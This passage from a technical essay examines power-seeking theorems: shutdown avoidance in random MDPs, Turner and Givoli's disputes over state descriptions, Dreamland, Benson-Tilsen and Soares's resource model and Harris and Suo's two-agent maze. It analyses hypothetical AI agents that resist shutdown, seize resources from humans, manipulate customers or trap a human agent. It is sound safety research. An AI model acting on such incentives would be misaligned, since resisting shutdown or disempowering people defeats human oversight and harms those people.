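Almost every Garnet of the size that Geist and colleagues used is communicating. The most likely exception is a Garnet with a state that no other state leads to. The other 29 states have 116 state-action pairs, each of which has a 28/30 probability of not leading to a given state, so the probability that none of them leads there is (28/30)¹¹⁶, or about 0.0003. With 30 states, this happens in roughly one Garnet in a hundred. An absorbing state cannot occur with a branching factor of 2, and two states could trap the agent only if all eight of their state-action pairs led to those same two states, out of 435 possible pairs of destinations.

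Computer scientists have studied random transition graphs with deterministic moves as random deterministic finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton moves between states as it reads letters, so it has the dynamics of a deterministic MDP if the letters are treated as actions. Cai and Devroye (2015), in *The graph structure of a deterministic automaton chosen at random*, drew the destination of every action independently and uniformly from all n states. They gave a new proof of Grusho's theorem that, with at least two actions, the probability that a fixed share of the states can all reach one another tends to 1 as n grows. *Random Deterministic Automata With One Added Transition* (2024) adds that this large region is the only one the agent can't leave, and that its share of the states depends only on the number of actions and exceeds one half.

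A short calculation gives the share, ν. The νn states in the region have kνn actions between them, and each leads to a given state with probability 1/n, so all of them miss that state with probability about e^(−kν). A state belongs to the region if at least one of them hits it. Therefore

ν = 1 − e^(−kν),

which gives 0.80 for two actions, 0.94 for three and 0.98 for four.

An agent that starts outside the region will usually enter it and never leave. Every action eventually leads there, so this irreversible step does not involve a choice between different futures. The exceptions are loops outside the region, where the agent could circle forever or leave permanently. Cai and Devroye proved that there are at most a few of these loops, all short, and that the other states outside the region mostly form branching paths. The expected number of loops of length ℓ is (k(1−ν))^ℓ/ℓ. Summed over all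 lengths, this gives about one loop in every two graphs for k = 2 and one in every twelve for k = 4, regardless of the number of states.

An absorbing state is much rarer still. All k of its actions must lead back to it. This has probability 1/nᵏ, so the expected number of absorbing states per graph is n^(1−k). With 100 states and four actions, that is an average of one absorbing state per million graphs. A self-loop state needs only one action that leads back to it, and a graph has about k such states on average. Many deterministic random graphs therefore have enough self-loop states for the long-run corollary to apply. But self-loop states are not shutdown states, because an agent that settles in one can still leave.

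Turner and colleagues judged that forks between separate futures "seem reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions". That is plausible, but random graphs with two or more actions per state hardly ever have irreversible actions that matter. If a researcher sampled such graphs and found no tendency to seek power, the result would mostly show that the generator does not produce anything like death or shutdown.

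### Shutdown added to a random world

Suppose a modeller adds a single shutdown state to a large Garnet, with an extra action that leads there. The copy condition still fails. Let X be the reward of shutdown, and let g be the best long-run average for an agent that stays on. A patient agent stays on if X is less than g. When X is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the other rewards, the chance of this is the mean of g, as in the candy example:

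P(the agent stays on) = E[g].

A policy chosen without looking at the rewards would get an average reward of 1/2. The best policy does better whenever the agent has a real choice, so staying on is optimal more often than shutdown. This result doesn't require copies. The probability that staying on is optimal also equals the POWER, at γ = 1, that the working states had before the modeller added shutdown.

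How strongly the agent tends to stay on depends on how well it can control which states it reaches. In the world of 99 self-loop states, the probability of staying on is 0.99. In a Garnet, the agent cannot stay in a good state and must keep choosing among actions with random outcomes. Suppose it has four actions, the branching factor is 2, and it always takes the action with the best expected next reward. That expected reward is the highest of four random mixtures of two uniform draws, which averages about 0.75. Planning further ahead raises this somewhat. Adding more states does little, because the agent still has only four actions to choose from at each step.

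If the agent can't steer after it avoids shutdown, the tendency to avoid shutdown can disappear or reverse. Suppose an agent either shuts down at the start or drifts for ever through a very large world. Under uniform rewards, drifting earns very nearly 1/2 per step, and shutdown is better half the time. Under the skewed distribution F(x) = x², drifting earns about 2/3 per step, and the reward of shutdown exceeds that with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so most reward functions favour shutdown. Without exact copies, the shape of the reward distribution matters again, as it did before Turner and colleagues turned to orbits.

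The reward rule that Geist and colleagues used also gives a figure near 0.9, but for a different reason. If one of the 30 states is shutdown, it has no reward in 90% of cases, and any rewarded state elsewhere then makes staying on worthwhile. In the other 10%, its reward is between 1 and 2 on every step. To match this, an agent that stayed on would have to spend more than half its time in the other two rewarded states, which is seldom possible in a Garnet.

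The number of absorbing states matters even more. With m shutdown states, each with its own uniform reward and its own action leading to it, the agent stays on only if all m rewards fall below g. The probability of this is the mean of gᵐ. If g is close to 0.75, the probability is about 0.75 for one shutdown state, 0.56 for two and 0.42 for three, so three are enough to make shutdown more likely than staying on. In the world of 99 self-loop states, this would take 100 shutdown states. Absorbing states are attractive in a Garnet because they are the only places where an agent can keep collecting a good reward.

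Some generators include absorbing states by design. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) presents a testbed for learning algorithms in which the user sets the share of terminal states and the program draws deterministic transitions at random. Its experiments use eight states and eight actions with a share of 0.25, so two of the eight states are absorbing. With the same share, a world of 1,000 states with four actions and uniform IID rewards would have 250 absorbing states, and only about three of the other 750 would happen to have an action that leads back to the same state. The best of 250 uniform rewards averages 0.996, and the agent would have almost no other way to earn that much forever, so a patient agent would end up in a terminal state in nearly every draw.

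Rajan and colleagues' program instead rewards certain sequences of states, and the formula for the possible sequences counts only non-terminal states. Terminal states never give a reward, so a patient agent avoids them whenever it can keep returning to a rewarded sequence. With the same dynamics, the earlier reward rule makes shutdown nearly certain, while this one makes avoidance nearly certain. That choice is fine for a testbed for learning algorithms, but a count of agents avoiding terminal states there would largely measure the designers' reward rule.

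No published study appears to measure POWER, or the optimality probability of power-seeking actions, over a large sample of random MDPs. Turner and colleagues released code that computes both in small deterministic MDPs, so a modest survey looks feasible. It would have to compare actions within each graph. If it drew a new graph with every reward function and counted how often each action was optimal, each of four actions would be optimal about a quarter of the time, because the generator treats their labels alike.

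### Copies that are almost exact

Ofer Givoli argued in online exchanges with Turner that random probabilities can also prevent the theorems from applying in environments with an obvious structure. For example, one action might lead to many options while another kills the agent immediately with probability 0.7515746. If that exact number appears nowhere among the transitions that follow the first action, no relabelling can produce the required copy, so the theorems do not apply. Givoli concluded that they almost never apply in stochastic environments, even though the definitions allow for randomness.

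Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man illustration depends on the ghosts moving deterministically except in a mode in which they cannot kill Pac-Man. Givoli considered a version in which at least one ghost always moves at random. The game-over screen shows where the ghosts were, so a player who stays alive for now can never be sure of reaching one particular screen later. Immediate death leads to one screen with certainty, so its long-run pattern has all the time in a single state. The patterns of a player who survives include no copy of this one, so the corollary fails, even though surviving seems just as useful as before.

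Turner replied that environments that almost have the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems, and that most environments people think about do seem to have them. For rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Turner expected optimality probability to be Lipschitz continuous in the agent's options, meaning that a change in the options changes the probability by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change. Turner offered this as a quick sketch. In the paper, Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make theorem 6.13 hard to apply, and they leave "almost similar" sets of long-run patterns to future work. No general proof seems to have followed.

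The idea is easy to prove, at least for POWER. Suppose every long-run pattern available from s′ has a relabelled near-copy available from s that differs from it for at most a fraction ε of the time. With rewards between 0 and 1, the near-copy earns within ε of what the original earns. Relabelling does not affect averages under IID rewards, so at γ = 1 the POWER of s is at least that of s′ minus ε.

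Optimality probability is harder, because when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change in value can change which one is optimal. How often near-ties occur depends on the rewards. For example, an agent might be able to shut down or try to reach either of two final states, A and B. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.98, and otherwise the agent ends up permanently in D or E, with probability 0.01 each. If attempts never failed, the agent would prefer to stay on with probability 2/3 under uniform IID rewards, and for two thirds of the reward functions in every orbit with five different rewards.

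With the failures, the value per step of staying on is 0.98 times the larger of the rewards at A and B, plus 0.01 times each of the rewards at D and E. Its mean under uniform rewards is 0.98 × 2/3 + 0.01, or 0.663, which is also the probability that staying on is optimal. The drop from 0.667 without failures is tiny, as Turner expected.

But now consider the orbit of a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003 to the others. There are 120 arrangements:

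| Where the 0 falls | Arrangements | Arrangements that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| D or E | 48 | 48 |
| Shutdown | 24 | 0 |
| A or B | 48 | 24 |

When the 0 is at D or E, a 1% risk of landing there lowers the expected reward by more than the agent could gain from the best of the other states. Shutdown is therefore optimal in 72 of the 120 arrangements, compared with 40 if attempts never failed. Making failures rarer does not prevent this, because one can always choose nonzero rewards that are closer together.

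So near-symmetry preserves the tendency under uniform rewards but not in every orbit, and a guarantee for every orbit was the main advantage of the 2021 theorems over the earlier ones. In his sketch, Turner claims only that most orbits should still show the tendency. The exceptions matter because they contain the goals of an agent that wants above all to avoid one bad outcome and cares little about anything else. In a world with even slight risks, being switched off may be the best outcome for such an agent.

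## One world under different state descriptions

A Garnet comes with its states already numbered, but someone modelling a physical situation must first decide what counts as one state. Givoli argued in the exchanges with Turner that this decision alone can create or remove a tendency to seek power. An absorbing state in a diagram might represent a million states that look alike to people, in which case most reward functions would favour going there.

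### A log of past actions

Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it stays on, it makes two more two-way choices, which lead to one of four final states, or five counting shutdown. For a patient agent with uniform IID rewards, shutdown has POWER 1/2, staying on leads to POWER 4/5, and staying on is optimal with probability 4/5.

The state can also include a record of the agent's first three commands. Givoli illustrates this with a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. After switching itself off, the agent can still issue two commands. These move nothing, but they are recorded. They can produce four different records, so there are now four final shutdown states instead of one. The graph is now a tree in which every state branches in two until the last step. Under IID rewards, both first actions lead to states with POWER 4/5, and each action is optimal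 half the time. The same equality holds for any number of actions and steps, because all states at the same depth of such a tree have equal POWER at every discount rate.

The effect depends on whether the record continues after shutdown. Suppose the agent makes ten two-way choices after staying on, and these lead to only four final states. A record that stopped at shutdown would split those four states into 1,024 and leave shutdown as one state, raising the probability of staying on from 4/5 to 1,024/1,025.

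Turner made a similar point about Givoli's suggestion that a security camera could serve as the log. Givoli's log must keep recording the agent's commands after an explosion destroys the agent, but by then those commands no longer affect what the camera films. Givoli replied that one could instead imagine a robot sealed in a box, where its movements leave traces but affect nothing outside. On this view, the robot is effectively dead if the box is a small enough part of the world.

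Givoli also argued that complex worlds may contain such a log without anyone adding it. If the physics is deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present determines the past, including the agent's actions. Givoli made an exception for cases where several actions have the same effect. That exception covers a completely disabled agent, since none of its commands changes anything. Reversible physics therefore removes the tendency to avoid shutdown only if a switched-off agent's commands still leave traces.

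### What determines the list of states

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but later rejected this. A trained agent receives inputs and sends out actions in definite formats. If its next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, those formats and the dynamics of the world determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, someone might propose that death by the red ghost is five googolplex different states (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Turner replied that this is a checkable claim about how the game encodes its screens, and that it is false. Turner added that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to lead to immediate death.

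Another participant objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. One could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then be a single final state, and avoiding the ghost would have no advantage when final states are counted. Turner's approach was to predict what agents will do by combining the actual dynamics with beliefs about which interfaces people will build and which reward functions they will use with each. He did not claim that there is one correct interface, and this approach treats uncertainty about the interface as ordinary factual uncertainty.

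This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of states is arbitrary, but it gives no reason to favor IID rewards over other distributions. An interface determines which reward functions are possible but not how likely each one is. It rules out any reward function that depends on a difference the state does not record.

The dynamics alone don't determine which states count as the same. A natural rule is to merge two states whenever the agent faces the same possible futures from both. Before anyone assigns rewards, this rule would merge all absorbing states, because every action in an absorbing state leads back to that state. Shutdown would then be the same state as a finished pot of coffee. To keep them apart, the modeller has to assume that the difference could matter to an agent.

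### Whether the thesis applies in a tree

Givoli's next example was a chatbot that sells things to a customer and whose state is the full text of the conversation. This state naturally includes a log of the chatbot's own actions. If the log also includes messages sent after the customer has closed the browser window, the graph is a tree with constant branching. Turner agreed that POWER is then equal everywhere, but saw no problem with this, because most reward functions over such texts give no reason to prefer one kind of message to another.

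Givoli thought a sufficiently capable chatbot might still seek power. If its reward were the customer's payments, the best message might manipulate the customer, take over most of the world's computers and stop anyone from interfering. Givoli meant the state in this example to be the location of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the agent's chosen text appears at each step. Turner replied that nobody in such a world can take away the agent's options, because its text keeps appearing whatever happens. If each sequence of texts leads to its own state, the graph is the same as for an agent writing strings into numbered slots, and most reward functions favour no particular string.

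But Givoli had not been talking about most reward functions. A log is a tiny part of the world, and one can add it to any environment without affecting anything else. It would be strange if adding one made Bostrom's thesis inapplicable.

Turner responded by translating the goals along with the states. In the five-state example, an IID distribution gives shutdown one reward. When those reward functions are translated into the world with the log, each gives the same reward to all four shutdown records, so staying on is still optimal with probability 4/5. A new IID distribution over the eight final states draws a separate reward for each shutdown record, and the tendency to stay on disappears. The two distributions describe different populations of agents, because no agent in the first cares what the log contains and almost every agent in the second does.

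The two descriptions do not contradict each other about any one population of goals, but Turner and Givoli still disagreed about which population the thesis concerns. Turner calls something instrumentally convergent if most objectives in the environment encourage it, so under his definition the thesis does not apply in the tree. Givoli applies the thesis to the goals of AI systems that people are likely to encounter. Turner accepted that those goals would have a lot of structure, and that one should therefore still expect convergence in practice.

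Givoli's reading fits Bostrom's purpose better. Bostrom's thesis is meant to help predict how intelligent agents will behave, and an unread blog should not change that prediction unless it changes what the agents want. But on this reading, nobody can obtain the distribution over goals from the graph alone.

### Goals about histories

A log matters because it lets goals refer to the agent's actions. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, showed that with a log, any policy is optimal for some utility function. That function assigns 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. A robot that twitches forever maximises such a function, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A".

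It is harder to encourage an arbitrary sequence of actions when rewards depend only on states. Turner challenged Givoli to write a state-based reward function that would make a patient Pac-Man begin by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions exist, but they are hard to specify.

Turner later compared several kinds of goals in a world where the agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel per move. The example here uses four pixels and ten moves. If the first move flips the first pixel, the image freezes. Otherwise, all ten moves work and always change an even number of pixels overall, so the agent can produce eight of the sixteen possible images. The table assumes that all outcomes have different values and counts over every way of assigning those values to the outcomes.

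| What the agent values | Outcomes after freezing | Outcomes after the other three first moves | Share of arrangements that avoid freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 786,432 | 786,432/786,433 |
| The sequence of images and actions | 262,144 | 786,432 | 3/4 |

The dynamics are the same in every row. In the last row, each of the four first moves is best in a quarter of the arrangements, so there is no tendency. If what the agent values doesn't include its actions, the 262,144 outcomes after freezing merge into one, and the tendency becomes almost universal. The tendency is weaker for goals about the final image, because there are far fewer images than ways of reaching them.

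Turner inferred that a powerful agent might be far more dangerous with a random utility function over sequences of observations than with a random reward function over states. But almost every function counted in the middle row is a list of 786,433 unrelated numbers, which nobody would write down.

Givoli proposed giving more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions. A function that assigns an arbitrary 0 or 1 to each possible record of ten choices between two actions takes 1,024 bits to specify, while a function that ignores the record needs none of those bits. If each extra bit halves a function's weight, the arbitrary functions get very little weight. Turner objected that many simple functions also use the record, such as one that rewards any record beginning with a particular sequence of actions.

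The objection is correct, but such functions need not remove the tendency. Naming a sequence of ten two-way actions takes ten bits, so each of these functions loses a factor of 1,024 in weight. There are also 1,024 such sequences, so the functions keep the same total weight however long the sequences are. Half of the sequences begin with shutdown and half with staying on. Suppose functions that ignore the log have 90% of the total weight and favour staying on in 4/5 of cases, while the rest are evenly split. The probability of staying on is then

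0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.8 without the log.

This restores most of the original tendency only if simple goals favoured staying on in the first place. Turner doubted that a preference for simplicity would guarantee that they do. In a regular tree, every distribution over reward functions that favours one action has a rearranged counterpart that favours another, so the choice of distribution needs its own argument. "Be switched off" is also a very short description of a goal. Which goals have short descriptions depends on the language used to describe them, and the same problem affects attempts to weight whole environments by simplicity.

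### Dreamland

Givoli's sealed box resembles Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Dreamland replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment, and each of its states leads to every other in one step.

If the agent can also remain in any dream state, Dreamland needs only three states to contain a relabelled copy of the right-hand room: one for the room's entrance and two for the states beyond it. Turner and colleagues' orbit theorem then implies that, at every discount rate, at least as many arrangements of any set of rewards favour entering Dreamland as favour going right.

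For a patient agent, one can count the final states directly. The rooms contain three states in which the agent can remain. With m dream states and IID rewards, the best of all these states lies in Dreamland with probability

m/(m+3).

This is 1/4 when m = 1, which is the ordinary shutdown state, 1/2 when m = 3, and 9/10 when m = 27.

In Thorstad's dilemma, defenders of the theorems must either accept this count or reply that agents would value the similar dream states similarly. He adds in his working paper that the second reply requires a discussion of how agents evaluate states and means giving up most of the theorems' results.

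Turner's position on Pac-Man implies a conditional form of the first answer. If the agent's inputs distinguish 27 dream states and its rewards are IID, it will usually go to Dreamland. But this would not give designers a general safety measure. An agent rewarded only for making coffee gets nothing in any dream state, so adding a million more would not draw it there. Dreamland fails to contain agents with ordinary tasks because their goals do not vary independently from state to state. Even if we accept the first answer, counting states does not predict where those agents will go.

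The second answer is easy to put into numbers. Suppose all dream states have one common reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 like the reward of each room state. The probability that Dreamland is best is then 1/4, however many states it has. The similarity need not be exact. If each dream state adds its own bonus of at most 0.1 to the common reward D, the best dream is worth at most D + 0.1. The chance that this exceeds the best of the three room states is at most

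∫₀¹ min(1, D + 0.1)³ dD ≈ 0.35,

even if Dreamland is infinitely large. An agent that finds all dreams nearly alike will therefore usually stay out.

But the three room states could also share a single reward. The agent would then be choosing between two uniform draws, and Dreamland would be best half the time. As with the grid, to recover the 3/4 probability of avoiding Dreamland, we must also assume that the room states differ in ways that matter to the agent and the dreams do not. Thorstad's example doesn't show that this assumption is false.

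Rewards can be attached to features of states rather than to each state separately. Turner gives an example in which the agent can go left to two final squares, both marked with a triangle, or right to three, marked with circles or a star. If each square has its own reward, the best one is on the right with probability 3/5. If the reward depends only on the shape, the probability rises to 2/3, because two of the three shapes are on the right. Features can also weaken a tendency. Turner notes that if a reward can depend only on whether the agent is alive or dead, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 in favour of survival can fall to 1 to 1.

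In Dreamland, if all the dreams share a single feature and each room state has its own, the probability of staying out is 3/4 for any m. If the features include how many sheep the agent has counted, there may be 27 different dreams again, and the probability of entering returns to 9/10. The modeller still has to choose which features to include, but now there is better evidence for the choice, because designers usually reward something they can measure, and anyone with access to the reward code can see what it is.

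Features that measure amounts cause another difficulty for the orbit argument. Turner considers an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, the agent learns to gather it. If all the weights are negative, the agent learns to discard all its resources. Swapping weights between resources doesn't change the signs of the weights, so the orbit argument cannot determine which behaviour is more common. That depends on the signs designers choose, and designers who reward resources usually want the agent to have more of them.

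## Worlds built with structure: resources and mazes

The StarCraft agent gathers resources because its reward function counts them. In the usual argument, an agent gathers resources because they let it do things elsewhere that it otherwise could not. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model based on this second reason, without rearranged rewards or random graphs. It appeared three years before the first version of Turner and colleagues' paper.

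### Regions and cheap lunches

The universe in this model consists of n regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent chooses one action for each region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also holds a set of resources, which it divides among the regions. Some actions are possible only where the agent has put the right resources, and an action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology that unlocks new actions or the means of travelling to a distant region. The agent's utility is a sum over regions,

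U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

and only the final state counts. The agent knows how everything works and follows a plan with the highest utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a cheap lunch if every action in the plan returns at least the resources it used and some action produces new ones. They give the example of solar panels, which eventually return the energy that went into them. But the definition allows no temporary loss, so panels qualify only if the modeller treats building them and recovering the energy as a single step.

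The main theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that all its states have the same utility. Let u be the most utility the agent can achieve in the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose a "cheap lunch" in this region would supply the resources for a plan that achieves more than u elsewhere, without using up anything that plan needs. Then every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because taking the lunch doesn't change the region's utility, and any plan that takes nothing from the region achieves at most u elsewhere.

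A second version covers agents that do care about the region. The conclusion still holds when the plan achieves more than u + Δ elsewhere, where Δ is the largest difference in utility between any two of the region's states.

These results take one utility function at a time and give a condition under which an agent with that function takes resources, whereas the orbit theorems count over goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add afterwards that most agents will have a strong incentive to meet this condition's demands, but they specify no distribution over utility functions. As an example of one, suppose there is a single other region, with p final states that the agent can reach unaided and q more that it can reach only with extra resources. If the utilities of these states are IID, the best state needs the extra resources with probability q/(p+q).

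But an agent with IID utilities is almost never indifferent to a region, because any two states get different values. An indifferent agent has to come from a more structured distribution of goals, in which each goal depends on only some parts of the world. Such goals seem to describe a coffee-making robot better than IID rewards do.

### A universe of bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with regions made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disordered). Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. The agent can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight.

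For example, a world might have two regions of four bits each. People live in the first, which starts with four 1s and which the agent gives weight w. The second starts with four 0s and has weight 1. Using only the second region, the agent can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns the whole human region for energy, it can flip all four bits in the second and get 4, but it loses 4w. The agent therefore burns the human region if w is less than 1/2 and leaves it untouched if w is above 1/2.

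Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent never leaves the human region alone, whatever its values. The example is an exception because the human region already looks the way the agent wants. If the region starts with several 0s, their conclusion holds. An agent that gives the region any positive weight will flip or burn all but at most one of the 0s, even if the residents prefer 0s. A high weight protects people only if the agent's utility function for their region also matches what they want.

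The model is also relevant to the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with plentiful energy elsewhere, one would have to show that stripping the Earth takes more resources than it yields, and each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. This reply works in the model because the agent acts in all regions at once and only the final state matters, so the agent loses nothing by dividing its attention or by delay.

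The reply also assumes that the agent still has a use for more energy. Suppose the example had a third region of four bits, and the agent were indifferent both to it and to the human region. Burning the third region would yield exactly the four units needed to flip every 0 in the second. Leaving the human region alone would then be optimal, although burning it would be equally good. If there were another four 0s to flip, the agent would burn both. Tipler's argument therefore works only for goals that leave the agent with no use for more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result for the bits avoids this case by assuming that the agent cares about every region except the human one.

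### Objections to the regional model

In his working paper, Thorstad accepts the theorems but denies that they support fears of human disempowerment. He finds the result about indifferent agents unsurprising, and compares such an agent to himself grinding coffee beans every morning. The second version, for agents that do care about humans, concerns trade-offs, and he argues that any sensible agent sometimes shifts resources. In his view, the alarming claim would be that a superintelligent agent is likely to find and prefer an option that takes enough resources to disempower humanity permanently.

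Philosophers have long discussed such trade-offs between people, nations and generations. Thorstad lists several ways they have found to block the worst ones, including moral constraints on maximising, extra weight for those who are worse off, risk aversion and bounded utilities. He asks why an agent clever enough to overpower humanity should have preferences too simple to include any of these, and calls this the wise fool problem.

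Thorstad also notes that the weights in the bit universe come from outside the model, presumably from designers. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This answers the worry about theft, but it does not help residents who like their 0s, because the agent would use the incoming energy to turn those 0s into 1s. Designers need the right utility function for the region, which a larger weight does not provide. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect specifying that function to be hard, since human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that the theorems do not support that claim. As with the orbit theorems, the disagreement is mostly about how well designers can specify what they want.

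One of his proposed fixes is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and ignore any act whose probability falls below a threshold. The theorems do not apply to such an agent because it no longer maximises utility over all feasible plans, but it still needs accurate estimates of human judgement. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would probably welcome the fix if it worked, since they recommend either building agents that do not maximise a utility function or giving them the right incentives towards human regions. Thorstad's 2026 critique defers discussion of their model to a longer version and concentrates on Turner and colleagues, whose framework most later theorems use.

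A commenter on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a doctoral student's plain-language summary, raised a more general caution. The commenter objected to calling instrumental convergence proven, because a toy model can only show that it happens in that model. That leaves open how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter expected convergence to hold up well on both counts.

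Some changes to the model would clearly matter. Having more resources never removes an option in the model, whereas a real agent that seizes territory may provoke its neighbours. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include other agents only as part of the rules for how a region changes, and they call for a better treatment of agents that compete for the same resources.

### One agent in a maze

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) explicitly adds a second agent to the environment. Harris and Suo did the work at Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded. Their worlds contain only cells and walls, with no resources. They first studied a single agent that can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, with IID rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

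In an open 3×3 grid, the centre has the most POWER and the corners the least. In a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells, at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and a junction's position in the maze hardly mattered. This is because, when γ is close to 0, POWER depends only on the reward distribution and the number of cells the agent can occupy on the next step. With n such cells, the n/(n+1) formula gives 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction.

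At γ = 0.99, the highest values had moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. A patient agent's best cell could be anywhere, so the agent benefits from being close, on average, to all cells. One of the outlying junctions is at least ten steps from the far corner, while a more central junction is within seven steps of every cell. Harris and Suo found the same shift from local junctions to central cells in an irregular world of 220 cells.

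They describe this as POWER becoming more concentrated as agents plan further ahead. The concentration is relative, because the maze is a communicating environment and POWER approaches 31/32 everywhere as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, one extra step on the way to the best cell lowers POWER by roughly 0.01 × 0.48, or 0.005. The 0.48 is the difference between the best of 31 rewards, which averages 0.97, and the others, which average about 0.48. The heat maps use the full range of colours at each discount rate, which makes small differences easy to see but also makes them look large.

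### Two agents with unrelated goals

The two-agent experiments model a human, H, and a powerful AI, A. For each sampled reward function, H learns an optimal policy while A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze H's policy and let A learn its best response. H's POWER is the average value that its frozen policies achieve against the optimised A, and A's POWER is the average value of its best responses. This order of learning represents an AI that adapts much faster than people do.

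A state now consists of both agents' positions, so the maze has 31 × 31 = 961 states. In the main experiments the two agents' reward functions were independent of each other. Harris and Suo computed both agents' POWER in every state and correlated the two sets of values. In the 3×3 grid, with 81 joint states, the correlation was about −0.5. They then computed it for the maze, both with the agents free to share a cell and with a rule against sharing:

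| Discount rate | Sharing allowed | Sharing forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

States that are good for one agent's unknown goals therefore tend to be bad for the other's, which Harris and Suo call instrumental misalignment by default. The more complicated layout did not change the sign of this relationship, and for short-sighted agents its strength was also similar. When sharing was allowed, A's POWER depended on its own position but hardly on H's, while H had less POWER when A stood at a junction. For example, with H in one particular cell and γ = 0.1, H's POWER was 0.680 when A was in a corridor and 0.653 when A was at a junction.

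This result is puzzling at first, because agents that can pass through each other seem to have nothing to compete for. It arises because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for each agent in every joint state, so whenever A moves, H faces a completely new set of rewards.

The effect is easy to calculate when γ is close to 0. Suppose H has four possible moves and A has three. H has learned to expect random moves from A, so it picks the move with the best average reward over A's three possible positions. A chooses by its own, unrelated rewards, so H's expected reward is that best average, about 0.67. If A has four possible moves, H averages over four positions, its own choice makes less difference, and its expected reward falls to about 0.65. These figures are close to the measured 0.680 and 0.653. A can predict H's move and choose its own favourite among k positions, so its POWER is k/(k+1)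 wherever H is.

H would do just as badly in this calculation if A kept moving at random. A takes nothing from H and only makes H's surroundings harder to predict. The same calculation for the 3×3 grid gives a correlation of about −0.6, so this unpredictability alone can produce a correlation of the size Harris and Suo found.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share a cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's. The two would then be uncorrelated across all 961 pairs of positions at every discount rate. The negative correlations in the table's first column therefore depend on goals that refer to both agents' positions. People do care what others around them are doing, but an IID draw over joint states makes H care as much about A's cell as about its own.

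Harris and Suo also varied how closely the two agents' goals matched. If both agents always have the same reward function, their POWER is identical in every state. When Harris and Suo mixed identical and independent goals in the 3×3 grid, the reward correlation had to reach about 0.2 before the POWER correlation rose to 0. That threshold depends on the same sampling rule and on how they mixed the goals.

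### When the agents can block each other

The rule against sharing a cell removes 31 joint states, leaving 930, and gives the agents a physical way to affect each other. At γ = 0.1, the rule weakens the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.45. When the agents are in neighbouring cells, each loses a possible move and both have less POWER, so these states raise the correlation. In the example above, the rule lowers H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 when A is in the corridor cell, which is next to H. When A is at the junction, H's POWER barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651, so H now has more POWER with A at the junction than with A in the corridor.

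At γ = 0.99, the rule has the opposite effect and strengthens the negative correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and A can trap H there by standing at the exit. A's POWER is highest when A is two steps from this blocking position and H is in one of the two vulnerable cells, where H's POWER is low.

This effect requires both the corridor and the rule. It also requires A to give enough weight to future rewards. When Harris and Suo varied the discount rate, they noticed that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. The sampled rewards probably contribute too, because A's rewards depend on H's position and A therefore gains something by controlling where H is. If A's rewards depended only on its own cell, trapping H would help A only by keeping H out of its way.

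None of these correlations measures how often the agents would come into conflict. Each joint state has equal weight, including states the agents would seldom visit, and small differences in POWER can produce a strong correlation.

Harris and Suo describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They ran hundreds of experiments and reported a handful. They believe misalignment by default is fairly robust but say they could be wrong. They did not test sparse rewards or rewards that follow a power law, which they consider more realistic than uniform ones. The choice of A's initial random policy also matters, because in early tests a deterministic one tended to leave H more vulnerable to A.

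To make such tests easier, Gladstone AI released its code as POWERplay, an open-source toolchain that can reproduce every figure in the series and run new environments. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) writes that POWERplay turned power-seeking incentives into a "measurable, reproducible quantity", but does not repeat the experiments. As of late 2026, there appears to be no independent replication or extension. An obvious extension would be to rerun the maze with each agent's reward tied to its own cell and with agents forbidden to share a cell. Any remaining correlation would then come from the agents getting in each other's way.

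## Random preferences in decision trees

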